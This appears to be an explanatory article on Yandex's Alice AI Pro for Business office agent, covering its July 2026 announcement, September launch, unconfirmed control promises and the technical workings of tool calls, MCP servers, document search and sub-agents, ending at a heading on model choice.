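# Yandex's universal AI agent for office work, announced in July 2026 and released as Alice AI Pro for Business

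## What did Yandex announce in July 2026?

On 30 July 2026 Yandex B2B Tech, the business-sales division of the Russian internet company Yandex, announced an AI agent for office work that it expected to take over a large share of the work of managers, accountants and other office staff. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through other software to reach a goal that a person has set. The division released the product in late September as Alice AI Pro for Business, which it describes as a universal AI agent, according to CNews' *Yandex B2B Tech запустила «Алису AI Про» для бизнеса* (2026). Yandex uses "universal" to mean that one agent should handle many office jobs, in place of a separate tool for each.

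Nearly all the public information about the July plan comes from Yandex itself. The fullest account, CNews' *Yandex B2B Tech выпустит универсального ИИ-агента*, relies on what Yandex Cloud representatives told the outlet, and the trade publication Sostav published much the same text from Yandex's press service. Neither reports a trial of the agent. Yandex seems to have aimed the news at its home market, since its English-language *Press Releases* list has nothing between the second-quarter results of 29 July and an item about shaded walking routes in Yandex Maps on 13 August.

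### Yandex and its business division

Yandex began as a search engine, introduced in September 1997, and now runs more than a hundred services, including taxis, an online marketplace, maps, and music and film streaming. Reuters' *Yandex reports 16% increase in Q2 revenue* (2026) calls it Russia's largest internet company. Its former parent, Yandex N.V., finished selling most of the Russian business to a consortium of Russia-based investors in July 2024, and 2025 was the group's first full year under a Russian joint-stock company. Group revenue that year was 1,441.1 billion roubles (about 18 billion dollars at the late July 2026 exchange rate), according to the results Yandex (2026) published in February.

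Yandex set up its B2B Tech division in 2024, according to its *Annual Report — 2025* (2026). The division has two main lines. Yandex Cloud rents computing power, storage and software to companies, and also installs some of its products on customers' own servers. Yandex 360 is an office suite with mail, file storage, a calendar, a task tracker and a wiki. More than 170,000 organisations used the suite at the end of 2025, and it had 8.1 million paid accounts, 2.2 million of them in large organisations, according to CNews' *Yandex B2B Tech объявляет финансовые результаты за 2025 год*. This customer base matters because an office agent is of little use without access to a company's mail and files, which many Russian companies already keep with Yandex.

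The July agent was to run on a third piece, Yandex AI Studio, the part of Yandex Cloud where companies use language models and build their own agents. Yandex AI Studio's *Yandex AI technologies, now in your hands* lists its components: an environment for making agents, a gallery of models, a search tool for company documents and the web, and speech recognition and synthesis. The gallery holds more than 30 models, some Yandex's and some open-source.

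Yandex's AI business brought in little revenue. AI Studio, which includes all of the company's AI services for businesses, earned 2 billion roubles in 2025, according to Yandex Cloud's report for the year. That was nearly double the 2024 figure, but only about 4% of the revenue of its division, B2B Tech, and about 0.14% of the group's. B2B Tech took in 48.2 billion roubles, 48% more than the year before and about 3% of the group's revenue. Yandex presents that sum as the revenue of the division's two main lines, but the separate figures it gives, 27.6 billion for Yandex Cloud and 18.4 billion for Yandex 360, add up to 46 billion. The rest presumably comes from smaller services that Yandex counts alongside Yandex 360, its office suite.

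### From chatbot to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which text comes next. It processes text in small units called tokens. A short, common word may be one token, and a long word may be several. Suppliers usually charge by the token for both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. An ordinary chatbot is a language model behind a chat window. It replies to the user's message, then does nothing until the user types again.

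One of Yandex's examples from July shows how an agent differs from a plain chatbot. An employee in the purchasing department wants to compare offers from several suppliers, choose the best and arrange the purchase. With a chatbot, the employee finds the offers in the mailbox, copies them into the chat and gets a comparison, perhaps with a recommendation. The employee still has to look up the supplier's record, fill in the contract, send it and file the paperwork.

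An agent starts from the same request, but it also has access to the mailbox, the contract templates and the purchasing system. The language model produces a first step, such as searching the mailbox for the offers. Ordinary software around the model runs that search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next step. This repeats until a contract is ready to send, at which point, according to Yandex, the software should stop and wait for the employee's approval. Grigory Atrepyev, the head of Yandex Cloud, later said in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» выпустит универсального ИИ-агента для бизнеса* (2026) that the user only has to state the goal correctly, for instance a quarterly financial report, and give the agent access to the right systems.

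Some products fall between a chatbot and an agent, such as the Alice Pro chat that Yandex added to Yandex Mail in April 2026. www1.ru's *AI Secretary Appears in Yandex Mail* (2026) describes how the assistant reads messages and attachments without the user copying them, and can add up expenses from receipts. It still only gives the user an answer. An agent's mistake can do harm immediately, for example by sending a supplier a contract in error, while a bad comparison in a chat window does no harm until somebody relies on it.

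### The promises

CNews and Sostav give the same set of commitments, with small differences in detail:

- The agent would take on a significant part of the duties of managers, analysts, accountants, marketers and procurement specialists, among others.
- It would be able to do 30 to 50% of the tasks of office employees, which take up to a third of their working time.
- One chat would give access to all of a company's work applications. Yandex's examples were AmoCRM, a program for managing customer relations, and Kontur.Focus, a service for checking business partners.
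- Users could let the agent into company systems in their own name, and it would then have the same rights as they have.
- Every important action would need confirmation from a person, and the company could restrict which data and systems the agent reached.
- The company could go back over the agent's whole chain of decisions and see which tools it had used and which data and systems it had opened.
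- The agent would work in the background and send a notification when it finished. It could also work to a schedule, for example by sending a report on new technical-support requests every morning.
- Employees could pick skills from a catalogue, with names such as "Financier" or "HR specialist", or make their own without writing code. A skill is a stored set of instructions for one kind of work task; to make one, a user would name the data sources and describe the procedure in ordinary words.
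- Release would come by the end of September 2026.

The examples went well beyond summarising meetings and long documents, which chatbots already did. Besides the purchase, Yandex described an agent that fills in contracts from a template, sends them to the other party and draws up the closing documents, which Russian firms use to confirm that a job is done. ServerNews, a Russian site that covers servers and data centres, also listed checking applications and assessing job candidates.

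The 30 to 50% figure is a share of tasks, which Yandex said take up no more than a third of the working day. Even an agent that did all of them perfectly would therefore save at most about 13 hours of a 40-hour week, and less after the employee had spent time checking its work and approving its actions. The wording also varies between reports. CNews wrote in its headline that the agent would automate up to half of *routine* tasks, a more modest claim than the one in its article, which refers to office employees' tasks in general. Neither outlet reports a study or method behind the figure.

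Yandex also did not say in July which actions would count as "important" enough to need approval. An employee who had to approve every outgoing email would spend the day supervising the agent, but if only payments needed approval, the agent could send many messages in the employee's name before anyone checked them.

Artur Samigullin, the head of Yandex AI Studio, described the plan as "a kind of operating AI system for business". The Russian phrase plays on "operating system", the software, such as Windows, through which people use the other programs on a computer. He meant that companies had so far automated their work by combining many ready-made AI applications or building their own, and would now get one product that each employee could adapt to his or her own tasks. ServerNews explained that staff would keep familiar tools such as Excel but work with them through AI agents. On that reading,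 the comparison is fair for the user, since the chat would become the place where work starts. But unlike an operating system, which controls the programs that run on it, Yandex's agent would depend on the terms set by services such as AmoCRM and Kontur.Focus.

### What Yandex already sold

AI Studio customers could already do several of the things Yandex promised, but they had to build an agent first. On 24 September 2025, at its annual conference, Yandex presented a new version of AI Studio with an "Agent Atelier", where customers could use a visual interface to choose a model, connect tools such as a customer database and set rules for the agent's behaviour. According to Yandex Cloud's *Yandex Neuro Scale 2025 Product Digest* (2025), customers could also chain steps together without code in a tool called Workflows and run the result on a schedule. A catalogue called MCP Hub supplied ready-made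 links to other systems. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that lets a model call outside tools and data sources.

Yandex also sold narrower agents and assistants. Neuroanalyst, which works inside the company's data-analysis service, reads charts and tables and writes conclusions from them. More than 1,500 companies had used it by the end of 2025. Other assistants helped customers set up cloud servers or run databases, and Yandex said these would take over up to 30% of its clients' routine tasks. That claim covered technical staff working in Yandex's cloud. Ten months later, the company claimed a higher figure for office employees of all kinds.

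The equivalent product in Yandex 360 was Alice Pro, which Yandex launched in October 2025 to answer questions about a user's files and email. Yandex later added the assistant to the mailbox.

The nearest forerunner of the July agent arrived in March 2026, when Yandex let AI Studio customers build what it called reasoning agents on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it gives a result, which helps with complex tasks. Yandex said that agents on this model could reason and use outside applications at the same time, for example to compare suppliers' tender bids, according to CNews' *Yandex B2B Tech открыла бизнесу возможность создавать рассуждающих ИИ-агентов*. The same update let customers run all of AI Studio on their own servers. It also introduced a separate rate for "tool tokens", the text that an outside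 program returns to the model. For some models, these tokens cost a quarter of the normal price. Agents that take many steps quickly accumulate such text, so the discount reduced the part of the bill that agents increase most.

Customers created more than 30,000 agents in AI Studio in the first half of 2026, and agents accounted for about 30% of the tokens used there, according to Yandex Cloud (2026). Total use through the platform's API passed 597 billion tokens in those six months, 18 times as much as a year earlier. AI Studio's monthly recurring revenue grew far more slowly, and in June it was 1.8 times that of the previous June. The two measures don't cover quite the same thing, but such a wide gap suggests that customers were paying much less per token than the year before. Yandex had good reason to look for a product it could sell to whole offices as well as to the developers who build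 on its models.

The mining company Nornickel, one of the platform's large customers, had by then made more than 30 separate agents for its offices and plants. Samigullin said companies would no longer need to assemble collections like this. In March, a customer had to build an agent before it could compare tender bids. The agent announced in July would come ready-made, work with the employee's own access rights and go on from comparing bids to the purchase.

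## Did the agent arrive on time, and was it what had been promised?

Yandex met its September deadline. Alice AI Pro for Business went on sale to every customer of Yandex AI Studio on 24 September 2026. It is harder to establish whether the agent did everything Yandex had promised in July. The launch notice gives some detail on skills and connections to other software, but does not mention the approvals and activity records that Yandex had offered as safeguards. Yandex also advertised installation on customers' own servers, which was probably not yet available.

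### Two launches in one month

Yandex first released a simpler product. On 8 September it launched Alice AI for Business, a ready-made assistant for organisations that use Yandex 360. By then, more than 185,000 organisations did, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» представил «Алису AI для бизнеса»*, and any other company could register with Yandex 360 and use the assistant free for three months. In its "Tasks" mode, the assistant carries out chains of actions and works with outside services. For example, a manager can have it go through a meeting recording, pick out what people agreed to do and assign them the tasks. Yandex added that a customisable version would soon follow in Yandex Cloud for companies with stricter security and data storage requirements.

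Grigory Atrepyev of Yandex Cloud previewed the new version for Vedomosti on 22 September. He described a universal agent that would use all of an employee's work applications, and expected staff to do less by hand and spend more time managing agents. For now, though, he called an agent an additional tool that saves time on routine tasks, a much more cautious claim than Yandex had made in its July announcement.

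Yandex B2B Tech presented Alice AI Pro two days later at Yandex Scale, a conference held in Moscow and online. Yandex lists the English press release under 29 September, five days after the Russian launch.

Инк, the Russian edition of the business magazine *Inc.*, sorted five announcements from the conference into what companies could use at once and what Yandex was promising for later. It counted Alice AI Pro among the two that small and medium-sized firms could already use. DataLens Platform, a new product for storing and analysing company data, was open only to applicants for early access, with general release due in early 2027. Инк relied on Yandex's statements and materials for the product facts, so its article confirms that the agent was on sale but not that it worked well.

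### Is it the agent from July?

It is safe to infer that Alice AI Pro for Business is the agent Yandex announced in July, although neither CNews' launch notice nor ServerNews' conference report mentions that announcement. In July Yandex promised a "universal AI agent" on AI Studio technology by the end of September, with a catalogue of skills that staff could extend without writing code. It released a "universal AI agent" with such a catalogue in AI Studio in September, on time. Artur Samigullin of AI Studio spoke for the product both times. Vedomosti's headline for the Atrepyev preview was also almost the same as the one CNews had used in July.

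In July, Samigullin had called the product a kind of operating AI system for business, but at the launch he spoke of a single AI interface for most tasks. Yandex had announced a new product in July, and now also presented the agent as an extended version of its corporate assistant. Alice AI Pro arrived in AI Studio under the July description, while Yandex sells the ready-made assistant through Yandex 360. One could still argue that the July plan covered both September releases, since the ready-made assistant also carries out tasks of several steps and connects to amoCRM, one of Yandex's examples in July.

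### How the two products differ

Yandex aims Alice AI for Business at companies of any size that want to start straight away. Employees don't need programming skills or experience writing elaborate requests. The assistant runs in the Yandex 360 cloud. ServerNews reported that Yandex keeps company data separate from employees' personal use of Alice and, by default, does not allow that data to be used for training models. The assistant works with the main Yandex 360 applications, and users can also connect it to four outside systems: amoCRM, Bitrix24, the accounting software 1C and Spark, a service for checking business partners.

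Alice AI Pro is for banks, retailers, industrial groups and other companies with special requirements for storing and processing data. Customers buy it through AI Studio, choose its language model and can write skills for specialist jobs. It can also run on the customer's own servers. Samigullin told Инк that Yandex was concentrating on large business, where most of the money is, but that anybody, even a private person, could subscribe without applying to a sales department.

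The difference in customisation has since narrowed. On 8 September Yandex presented building skills and plugins as a feature of the customisable version (plugins are ready-made connections between the agent and outside applications). In mid-November it let companies build private plugins for Alice AI for Business too, to reach their own customer databases, warehouse systems or internal help desks, according to CNews' *«Алиса AI» запускает каталог плагинов* (2026). Alice AI Pro now differs mainly in offering a choice of model and the option of using the customer's own servers.

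### Four products with similar names

Yandex has used the word "Pro" in several ways. In April 2024 it launched Alice Pro, a paid consumer option that gave its voice assistant, Alice, a stronger language model. The option cost 100 roubles a month on top of the Yandex Plus subscription and had more than a million subscribers by that September, according to www1.ru's *More than a million subscribers* (2024). Yandex later renamed it Alice Plus, added features such as a research agent and raised the price from 99 to 199 roubles, according to AndroidInsider.ru. The new name was in use by 2 April 2026, when it appeared in www1.ru's *Alice Became an Analyst* (2026).

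The old name, Alice Pro, remained in use because the work assistant in Yandex 360 also had it. www1.ru was still using it for that assistant twelve days after the article on Alice Plus. Yandex also advertised a work assistant under that name at a Russian technology fair that spring. Alice AI for Business seems to have replaced that assistant, since it too has a panel in Yandex Mail and works with a user's files and messages.

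A 2024 article about "Alice Pro" is about a consumer subscription, and one from spring 2026 is probably about the Yandex 360 assistant. Neither product is the September 2026 agent, so subscriber numbers for the consumer option don't measure how many companies use Alice AI Pro.

### Promise and delivery

The middle column of the table is based on the launch notice of 24 September. "Delivered" means that Yandex announced the feature as available, and "not confirmed" means that the notice contains nothing definite about the feature.

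| Promise in July | Alice AI Pro at launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release by the end of September 2026 | On sale to all AI Studio customers from 24 September | Delivered |
| Help for many office professions | More than 120 ready-made skills, for designers, analysts, lawyers, finance and purchasing staff, among others | Delivered |
| Employees can make their own skills without code | Available | Delivered |
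| One chat for all of a company's work applications | More than 20 plugins; companies can connect other services themselves through the MCP standard | Partly delivered |
| Work in many steps, up to arranging a purchase or sending a contract | "Complex" tasks in general; the specific examples are adding a task to the tracker, sending an email and arranging a meeting | Partly delivered |
| The same access rights as the employee, within limits set by the company | The agent uses the employee's applications once it has access; no detail on rights or limits | Not confirmed |
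| A person confirms every important action | No information | Not confirmed |
| The company can check the agent's decisions, tools and data | No information | Not confirmed |
| Work in the background and to a schedule | No information | Not confirmed |
| 30 to 50% of office employees' tasks | Yandex did not repeat the figure | Not confirmed |

Yandex also delivered features not on the July list, such as a choice of model and specialised sub-agents, which the main agent creates for parts of a large task.

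The examples became more modest between the two announcements. In July they extended to arranging a whole purchase, but Samigullin's in September were tasks an employee can do in a minute or two. The catalogue does include skills for purchasing staff, so the agent may well be able to arrange a whole purchase, but Yandex did not describe it doing so at the launch.

None of the promises about control has been confirmed, and a company would want these settled before it gave the agent access to its accounts. Indirect evidence suggests that some of the controls exist. The ready-made assistant acts only within the employee's access rights, and administrators can forbid it to delete or edit files, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» расширил возможности «Алисы AI для бизнеса»* (2026). For companies' private plugins, an administrator can also require confirmation of any action that changes data. It would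 be odd for Yandex to leave such controls out of the version it sells to banks. The complete record of the agent's decisions is less certain, because Yandex's autumn announcements about the ready-made assistant don't mention one either.

### Installation on customers' own servers

The July promises, as Sostav reported them, did not include installation on customers' own servers. On 8 September, Yandex said that companies would be able to run the coming version entirely on their own servers or partly in the cloud. Atrepyev repeated this on 22 September, still in the future tense. Two days later, the launch notice said that customers *can* install Alice AI Pro on their own infrastructure and that the new version was already available by subscription. A reader would conclude from these two statements that a bank could install it that day.

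Инк, however, in its comparison of Alice AI Pro with rival products, listed the cloud as the current form of delivery and said on-premises and hybrid versions would follow by the end of the year, a date it attributed to the company. This account is more credible because it gives a date and because Инк had set out to distinguish working products from plans. The sentence in the launch notice could equally describe what the product is designed for.

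Customers had already been able to run AI Studio on their own servers since March, and Yandex Cloud offers on-premises and hybrid deployment across its platform. An experienced customer could presumably have used these to build something similar in-house, but Samigullin had presented the new agent in July as a way to spare companies that work.

There was no sign of the on-premises version by early December. Yandex's English press releases up to 13 November don't include its launch, but this is weak evidence because they don't include the July announcement either. The Russian announcements of 16 and 30 November and 2 December don't mention it, though they were about other Alice products. Yandex still had until 31 December to meet the date that Инк reported.

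The wait matters most to the customers Yandex was targeting. A bank that is not allowed to send its documents to an outside cloud could not use Alice AI Pro on them. The October drone strikes on Yandex's data centres also gave other companies a reason to want a copy on their own machines.

### Since the launch

Yandex spent the autumn mostly on its other versions of Alice. On 16 November it opened a test version of a plugin catalogue shared by consumers and users of Alice AI for Business. The catalogue opened with more than 20 plugins, and any company can offer one, which Yandex checks before publication. With the right plugins connected, an employee can ask in the chat what the company spent most on last month or which goods sold best. CNews did not report whether Alice AI Pro, which also had more than 20 plugins at its launch, uses the same catalogue.

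Two weeks later, on 30 November, Yandex added features to Alice AI for Business. The assistant can now use chats and meetings from Telemost, Yandex's video-calling service, and takes account of the email the user has open. It can also tidy files on Yandex Disk, for instance by archiving documents more than a year old, and add new items from another document to a price list.

On 2 December Yandex opened a consumer agent called "Действуй!" ("Act!") to subscribers of Alice Plus. It can search websites, make telephone calls and work to a schedule, and the user confirms any purchase or booking. In a trial of several weeks, more than 9,000 people had sent it over 600,000 requests, about 67 each, according to CNews' *Все пользователи «Алисы AI» теперь могут попробовать ИИ-агента «Действуй!»* (2026). These are the only usage figures Yandex gave in any of these announcements, and they concern people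 looking for electricians and planning trips. By December, then, Yandex had an agent that could work to a schedule, one of the July promises that the notice for Alice AI Pro did not mention.

Yandex gave no customer or user numbers for Alice AI Pro at the launch or in later announcements. The headline figures in Yandex's *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026) cover the group as a whole, its advertising business and the Yandex Plus subscription. The quarter ended six days after the agent went on sale, so even a detailed breakdown could have shown very little. The 185,000 organisations Yandex mentions in connection with Alice AI for Business are Yandex 360's entire customer base. They could all use the ready-made assistant from its first day, but how many did is unknown.

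The only company Yandex named at the launch of Alice AI Pro was Nornickel, which was testing the agent and had helped work out industrial uses for it. Yandex wrote that other large companies were testing it too. No paying customer was publicly known by early December, ten weeks after the launch.

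## How does the agent carry out a task?

Yandex's announcements include only a few sentences on how Alice AI Pro works. Its manuals for AI Studio describe in far more detail how a model there calls a program or searches a company's files. It is a fairly safe inference that the agent works the same way, but these manuals mostly predate its launch and do not mention it. For details that Yandex does not cover, other companies' manuals show how such agents usually work.

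### From request to plan

The employee types a request in ordinary language. The software around the model adds standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use, then sends all of this text to the model as its context. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each new step the software sends the context again, along with whatever has happened since.

Yandex has not explained how the agent plans a complex task. In most agents, the model writes the plan as a list of steps, the software keeps the list in the context, and the model revises it as results arrive. Other agents have no list and produce one step at a time. A list helps with a purchase because some steps depend on others. For example, the agent can't look up a supplier's record until it has found the supplier's tax number in the offer.

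A request can also leave out something important, such as whether "the best offer" means the cheapest or the fastest. ServerNews reported that the programming agents Yandex presented at the same conference ask the user when they lack information or need approval. Alice AI Pro would need to do the same, but Yandex has not confirmed that it does, or said whether the employee sees the plan before work begins. In Yandex's consumer agent, "Act!", the user can follow the work in the chat and correct or stop it at any point, according to CNews.

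### Choosing a skill

Alice AI Pro came with more than 120 skills. A purchasing skill might contain instructions for the model to add delivery charges to every price, check each supplier's record, reject offers that miss the deadline and ask the employee before choosing. Nornickel helped work out uses that include checking documents against drafting standards and sorting costs into categories, CNews reported. Such work depends on a company's own rules, so it matters that employees can write their own skills.

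Yandex has published only two parts of a skill's format, the data sources and the description of the procedure. The guide *create skill*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes a more detailed format with a title, a description, instructions, attached files and a version number.

A skill's description usually determines whether the model ever receives its instructions. *AI Agent Skills*, a manual from the animation software company LottieFiles, describes how an agent compares the user's request with each skill's description and loads only the skill that fits. If 120 skills ran to 1,000 tokens each, loading them all would put 120,000 tokens into the context before work began. Loading a 40-token description of each, plus the chosen skill, would take 5,800. But a badly described skill may never load. If the description says only "tender analysis", the agent could miss the skill when an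 employee asks where to buy laptops.

A skill gives the agent a procedure but no access to anything. For example, an agent with a purchasing skill can't read emailed offers until someone connects the mailbox.

### Creating sub-agents

Alice AI Pro's main agent coordinates sub-agents that collect information and work with documents and company systems. The main agent also checks and combines their results. Yandex has not said how many sub-agents there can be, whether they all use the same model or whether they work at the same time.

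A sub-agent is usually the same kind of model as the main agent, working with a fresh context, a narrower assignment and perhaps fewer tools. The main agent might have it find the total price, delivery time and payment terms in one supplier's offer. The sub-agent returns a short report, and the rest of what it read never enters the main agent's context.

Using sub-agents helps most when there is a lot to read. Suppose a lawyer wants to know which of thirty 8,000-token contracts renew automatically. A single agent would have all 240,000 tokens in its context and would have to process them again at every later step. If a separate sub-agent reads each contract and returns a 200-token report, the main agent receives only 6,000 tokens. The sub-agents can also read at the same time, so the whole set may take little longer than the contract that takes longest to read.

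Other tasks are harder to split between agents. An agent can't fill in a purchase contract before the supplier is chosen, so a second agent would only have to wait for the first.

### Calling an application

When a step needs an application, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, for the software around it to carry out. Yandex Cloud's *Creating a simple text agent with a function call* shows a complete one. The developer gives the model a tool for looking up the weather, with a description of what it does and what information it needs. When the user asks about the weather in Krasnoyarsk, the exchange between the model and the software contains the following:

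```
Tool name:      get_weather
Arguments:      {"city": "Krasnoyarsk"}
Returned data:  {"city": "Krasnoyarsk",
                 "temperature": "12 °C",
                 "condition": "Cloudy, light breeze"}
```

The model then writes a sentence stating that it is 12 degrees and cloudy. Each call also has an identifier, so that the software can match each result to its call when several calls run at once.

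The weather tool in this example returns 12 degrees for any city at any time of year because the developer wrote that answer into the program, and the model repeats it as fact. An office agent depends on its tools in the same way. If the customer database holds an old price, the agent will use that price unless something else in its context contradicts it.

OpenAI's *function calling* describes the same sequence and adds that the model may respond to a result with another call instead of an answer. Each further call adds to the text that the model has to process. Yandex Cloud's *Calling a function from a model* shows this on a small scale with another weather example, in which the model reports one temperature. The first request takes 74 tokens of input, and the model's call takes another 14. The second request takes 108 tokens of input because it repeats the question and the tool description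 and adds the call and its result. The final answer takes 10 tokens, which brings the total to 206.

### MCP servers and plugins

Each application has its own technical rules for how other programs connect to it. An MCP server is a program that handles these differences for the agent. It gives the agent a list of tools in a standard format and translates each tool call into a request the application can process.

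For example, according to Yandex Cloud's *MCP server templates*, an agent can send the Kontur.Focus server a company's tax number and get back the company's details, a short report on its status and a reliability score. The amoCRM server can read and edit customer and deal records. The Yandex Tracker server can create tasks or change many at once.

Because MCP is an open standard, an application's owner can build one server for many assistants. CNews reported that Tochka Bank's server works with Claude, Cursor and Yandex AI Studio, among others. Linking five assistants separately to each of twenty applications would take 100 links. With a shared standard, 25 pieces of software are enough, one for each assistant and one for each application.

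The more than 20 plugins that came with Alice AI Pro overlap with direct MCP connections, because a plugin can contain an MCP server. Developers must prepare an MCP server to publish in the plugin catalogue that Yandex opened in November, according to CNews. An employee sets up a plugin by picking it from a list and giving it access. For a direct connection, the company's technical staff enter the server's address and access details and choose up to 50 of its tools, as Yandex Cloud's *Connecting an external MCP server to MCP Hub* explains.

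Yandex and its partners have named these applications:

| Type of connection | Applications |
|---|---|
| Plugins named at the launch of Alice AI Pro | Phygital+ (marketing images and video), AvangardAI (training for sales staff) |
| Ready-made MCP servers in AI Studio | Kontur.Focus, amoCRM, Yandex Tracker, Yandex Search, SourceCraft (software development) |
| Yandex 360's own MCP server | Mail, Disk, Calendar, Telemost, Wiki, Tracker, Forms |
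| Plugins for Alice AI for Business | Bitrix24, amoCRM, 1C, Spark, MoySklad (stock control), T-Investments, Tochka Bank |

The names MoySklad and T-Investments come from the business site RB.RU. Alice AI Pro should be able to use everything in the second and third rows, since it accepts MCP connections. It is less certain that it can use the plugins in the last row, although Tochka Bank's server works with AI Studio anyway. CNews' *Компании смогут добавлять новые возможности в «Яндекс 360» с помощью плагинов* (2026) describes a separate catalogue of more than 50 plugins for Yandex 360. Those add functions to the office suite, such as a button that turns an email into a task, and do not count towards the agent's 20.

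The Yandex 360 server opened in November as a preview. An agent that connects through it can draft an email but cannot send it, according to CNews' *«Яндекс 360» открыл доступ к своим сервисам внешним ИИ-агентам* (2026). This limit matters for the purchasing example, but Artur Samigullin of AI Studio said at the launch of Alice AI Pro that the agent would send emails itself. Yandex has not explained whether the agent reaches the mailbox by another route or the employee still has to press "send".

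### Searching the company's documents

A company's rules, price lists and contract templates are usually too long to fit in the context in full, so the agent has to search them for the relevant passages. Yandex Cloud's *Vector Store search indexes* explains how AI Studio does this for collections of up to 10,000 files.

The software first cuts every file into fragments. A second model then turns each fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent searches, the model turns the query into a vector as well, and the software looks for the fragments whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

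similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. A search for "dismissal" can therefore find a document that uses only the words "employment termination".

The search returns a set number of the closest fragments, each with a relevance score. It can also filter by labels, such as the date of the last update, which helps if a collection contains both old and new versions of the purchasing rules. The fragments are then added to the context for the model to work from.

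AI Studio cuts the text without regard to its meaning, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Neighbouring fragments share some text to limit the damage. Microsoft's *vector stores* gives typical settings of 800 tokens per fragment, an overlap of 400 tokens and at most 20 fragments passed to the model. With these settings, any passage of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one fragment, and a single search can add up to 16,000 tokens to the context. Developers can also set the fragment size and overlap in Yandex Cloud.

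Overlap doesn't help when a rule is on page 3 and its exception is in an appendix. The search may return only the rule, and the model can't tell from that fragment that an exception exists.

Yandex has not said whether Alice AI Pro uses this index. But the agent almost certainly includes some search of this kind, because Yandex said in July that a skill could use the company's internal knowledge base as a source, and Alice AI for Business has a knowledge base for templates, price lists and commercial offers.

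### Combining the results and reporting back

The main agent checks the sub-agents' reports and merges them. Yandex doesn't explain how the check works. In a typical design, the reports enter the main agent's context, and the model looks for gaps and contradictions before it writes the combined result. It can find two different prices for the same product this way, but the main agent has to open the original document again to find a clause that a sub-agent left out.

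Yandex promised that the agent would work in the background and notify the employee when it finished. AI Studio has the basic parts for background work. According to Yandex Cloud's *REST* manual, a request to a model there can include a setting for background work and a limit on the number of tool calls. Without a limit, an unsupervised agent can keep repeating a failing call and run up the bill.

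Scheduled work needs little more than a timer that submits a stored request, but getting approval is difficult when no employee is present. The daily report on support requests that Yandex gave as an example in July only requires the agent to read data, so it can run unattended at six in the morning. If the agent also had to answer those requests, it would have to wait for an employee or send the answers without approval.

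### A purchase from start to finish

Yandex's purchasing example uses all these parts. In this version, the three offers, the company's rule and most of the tool names are invented, and the steps are in the usual order for such agents. An employee asks the agent to compare the laptop offers in the mailbox, choose the best one and order 20 laptops, which must arrive within three weeks.

| Supplier | Price per laptop | Delivery charge | Total, roubles | Delivery time | Payment terms |
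|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 78,000 | 30,000 | 1,590,000 | 10 days | Half on signing, half before dispatch |
| Beta | 81,500 | None | 1,630,000 | 14 days | 30% on signing, the rest 30 days after delivery |
| Gamma | 74,000 | None | 1,480,000 | 35 days | 40% on signing, the rest on delivery |

The agent loads a purchasing skill, writes a plan and begins:

| Step | Call or action | Result |
|---|---|---|
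| 1 | `search_mail`: "laptops", last 14 days | Three emails, each with an offer attached |
| 2 | `search_documents`: "paying suppliers in advance" | A rule: pay no more than half the price before the goods arrive |
| 3 | `start_subagent`, three times, with one offer each | Three sub-agents start work |
| 4 | Each sub-agent calls `read_file` for its offer | Price, delivery time, payment terms and tax number |
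| 5 | Each sub-agent calls Kontur.Focus's `scoring` with the tax number | No warning signs for any supplier |
| 6 | The main agent merges the three reports | Gamma is too slow, Alpha wants all the money before dispatch, and Beta meets both conditions |
| 7 | The agent asks the employee to approve Beta | The employee agrees |
| 8 | `fill_template`: supply contract, Beta, 1,630,000 roubles | A draft contract |
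| 9 | `create_draft`: email to Beta with the contract | An unsent email |
| 10 | The employee reads the contract and sends the email | Beta agrees, and both companies sign |
| 11 | `prepare_payment`: Beta, 489,000 roubles | An unsigned payment order for the 30% advance |
| 12 | The employee signs the payment order at the bank | The bank pays Beta |
| 13 | `create_task`: check the delivery in 14 days | A task in Tracker |
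| 14 | The agent sends a notification | The employee learns that the order is complete |

The employee has to step in three times. Two of these follow from published limits. Agents that use the Yandex 360 server can't send email, and Tochka Bank lets an agent prepare a payment order, but the client has to sign it. The supplier approval in step 7 is an assumption, since Yandex has not listed the actions that need approval. It is also the most useful of the three, because Beta is the most expensive supplier, at 150,000 roubles more than Gamma, and the employee may know that the laptops could arrive two weeks late without much harm.

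Between steps 10 and 11, the agent may have to wait several days for Beta's reply. Something then has to restart it, such as a scheduled mailbox check each morning.

### What the three sub-agents cost

Yandex gave no measurements of its sub-agents' benefits or overhead at launch, but a rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the instructions, the skill and the tool list total 4,000 tokens, and each of the three offers is a single page of 1,000 tokens. One agent could request all three offers in the same step. It would process 4,000 tokens in that step and 7,000 in the next, for a total of 11,000.

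With three sub-agents, each one processes 4,000 tokens and then 5,000, which makes 27,000 for the three. The main agent processes 4,000 to start them and about 4,600 to read their short reports. The total is about 35,600 tokens, more than three times as many as a single agent would process. Shorter instructions for the sub-agents would reduce the difference. One agent is the better choice for three short offers, which total three pages, because sub-agents would save only seconds. Sub-agents might be the better choice for thirty long contracts, particularly if many steps followed the reading.

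Splitting the work can also introduce mistakes. Alpha wants half its money on signing and half before dispatch, so the buyer pays everything before the laptops arrive. A sub-agent could easily shorten this to "50% in advance". The main agent, which sees only the sub-agent's report, would then conclude that Alpha satisfies the company's rule and costs 40,000 roubles less than Beta. In step 7 the employee would get a comparison with the wrong supplier at the top. An instruction in the purchasing skill for each sub-agent to copy the payment clause word for word could prevent this, and would add perhaps 30 tokens per offer.

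## Which language models does it run on, and how good are they?

A company that buys Alice AI Pro can choose which language model it runs on, so two companies with the same skills and plugins could get quite different results. The launch notice in CNews does not name the available models or the default.

The consumer version of Alice AI automatically chooses which model to use. Since mid-September, it has used quick models for everyday requests and switched to a mode called "Expert" for tasks with many conditions, several documents or calculations, CNews reported. Alice AI Pro could do something similar, for instance by giving its sub-agents a cheaper model than the main agent, but the launch notice doesn't mention this.

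### What customers can choose from

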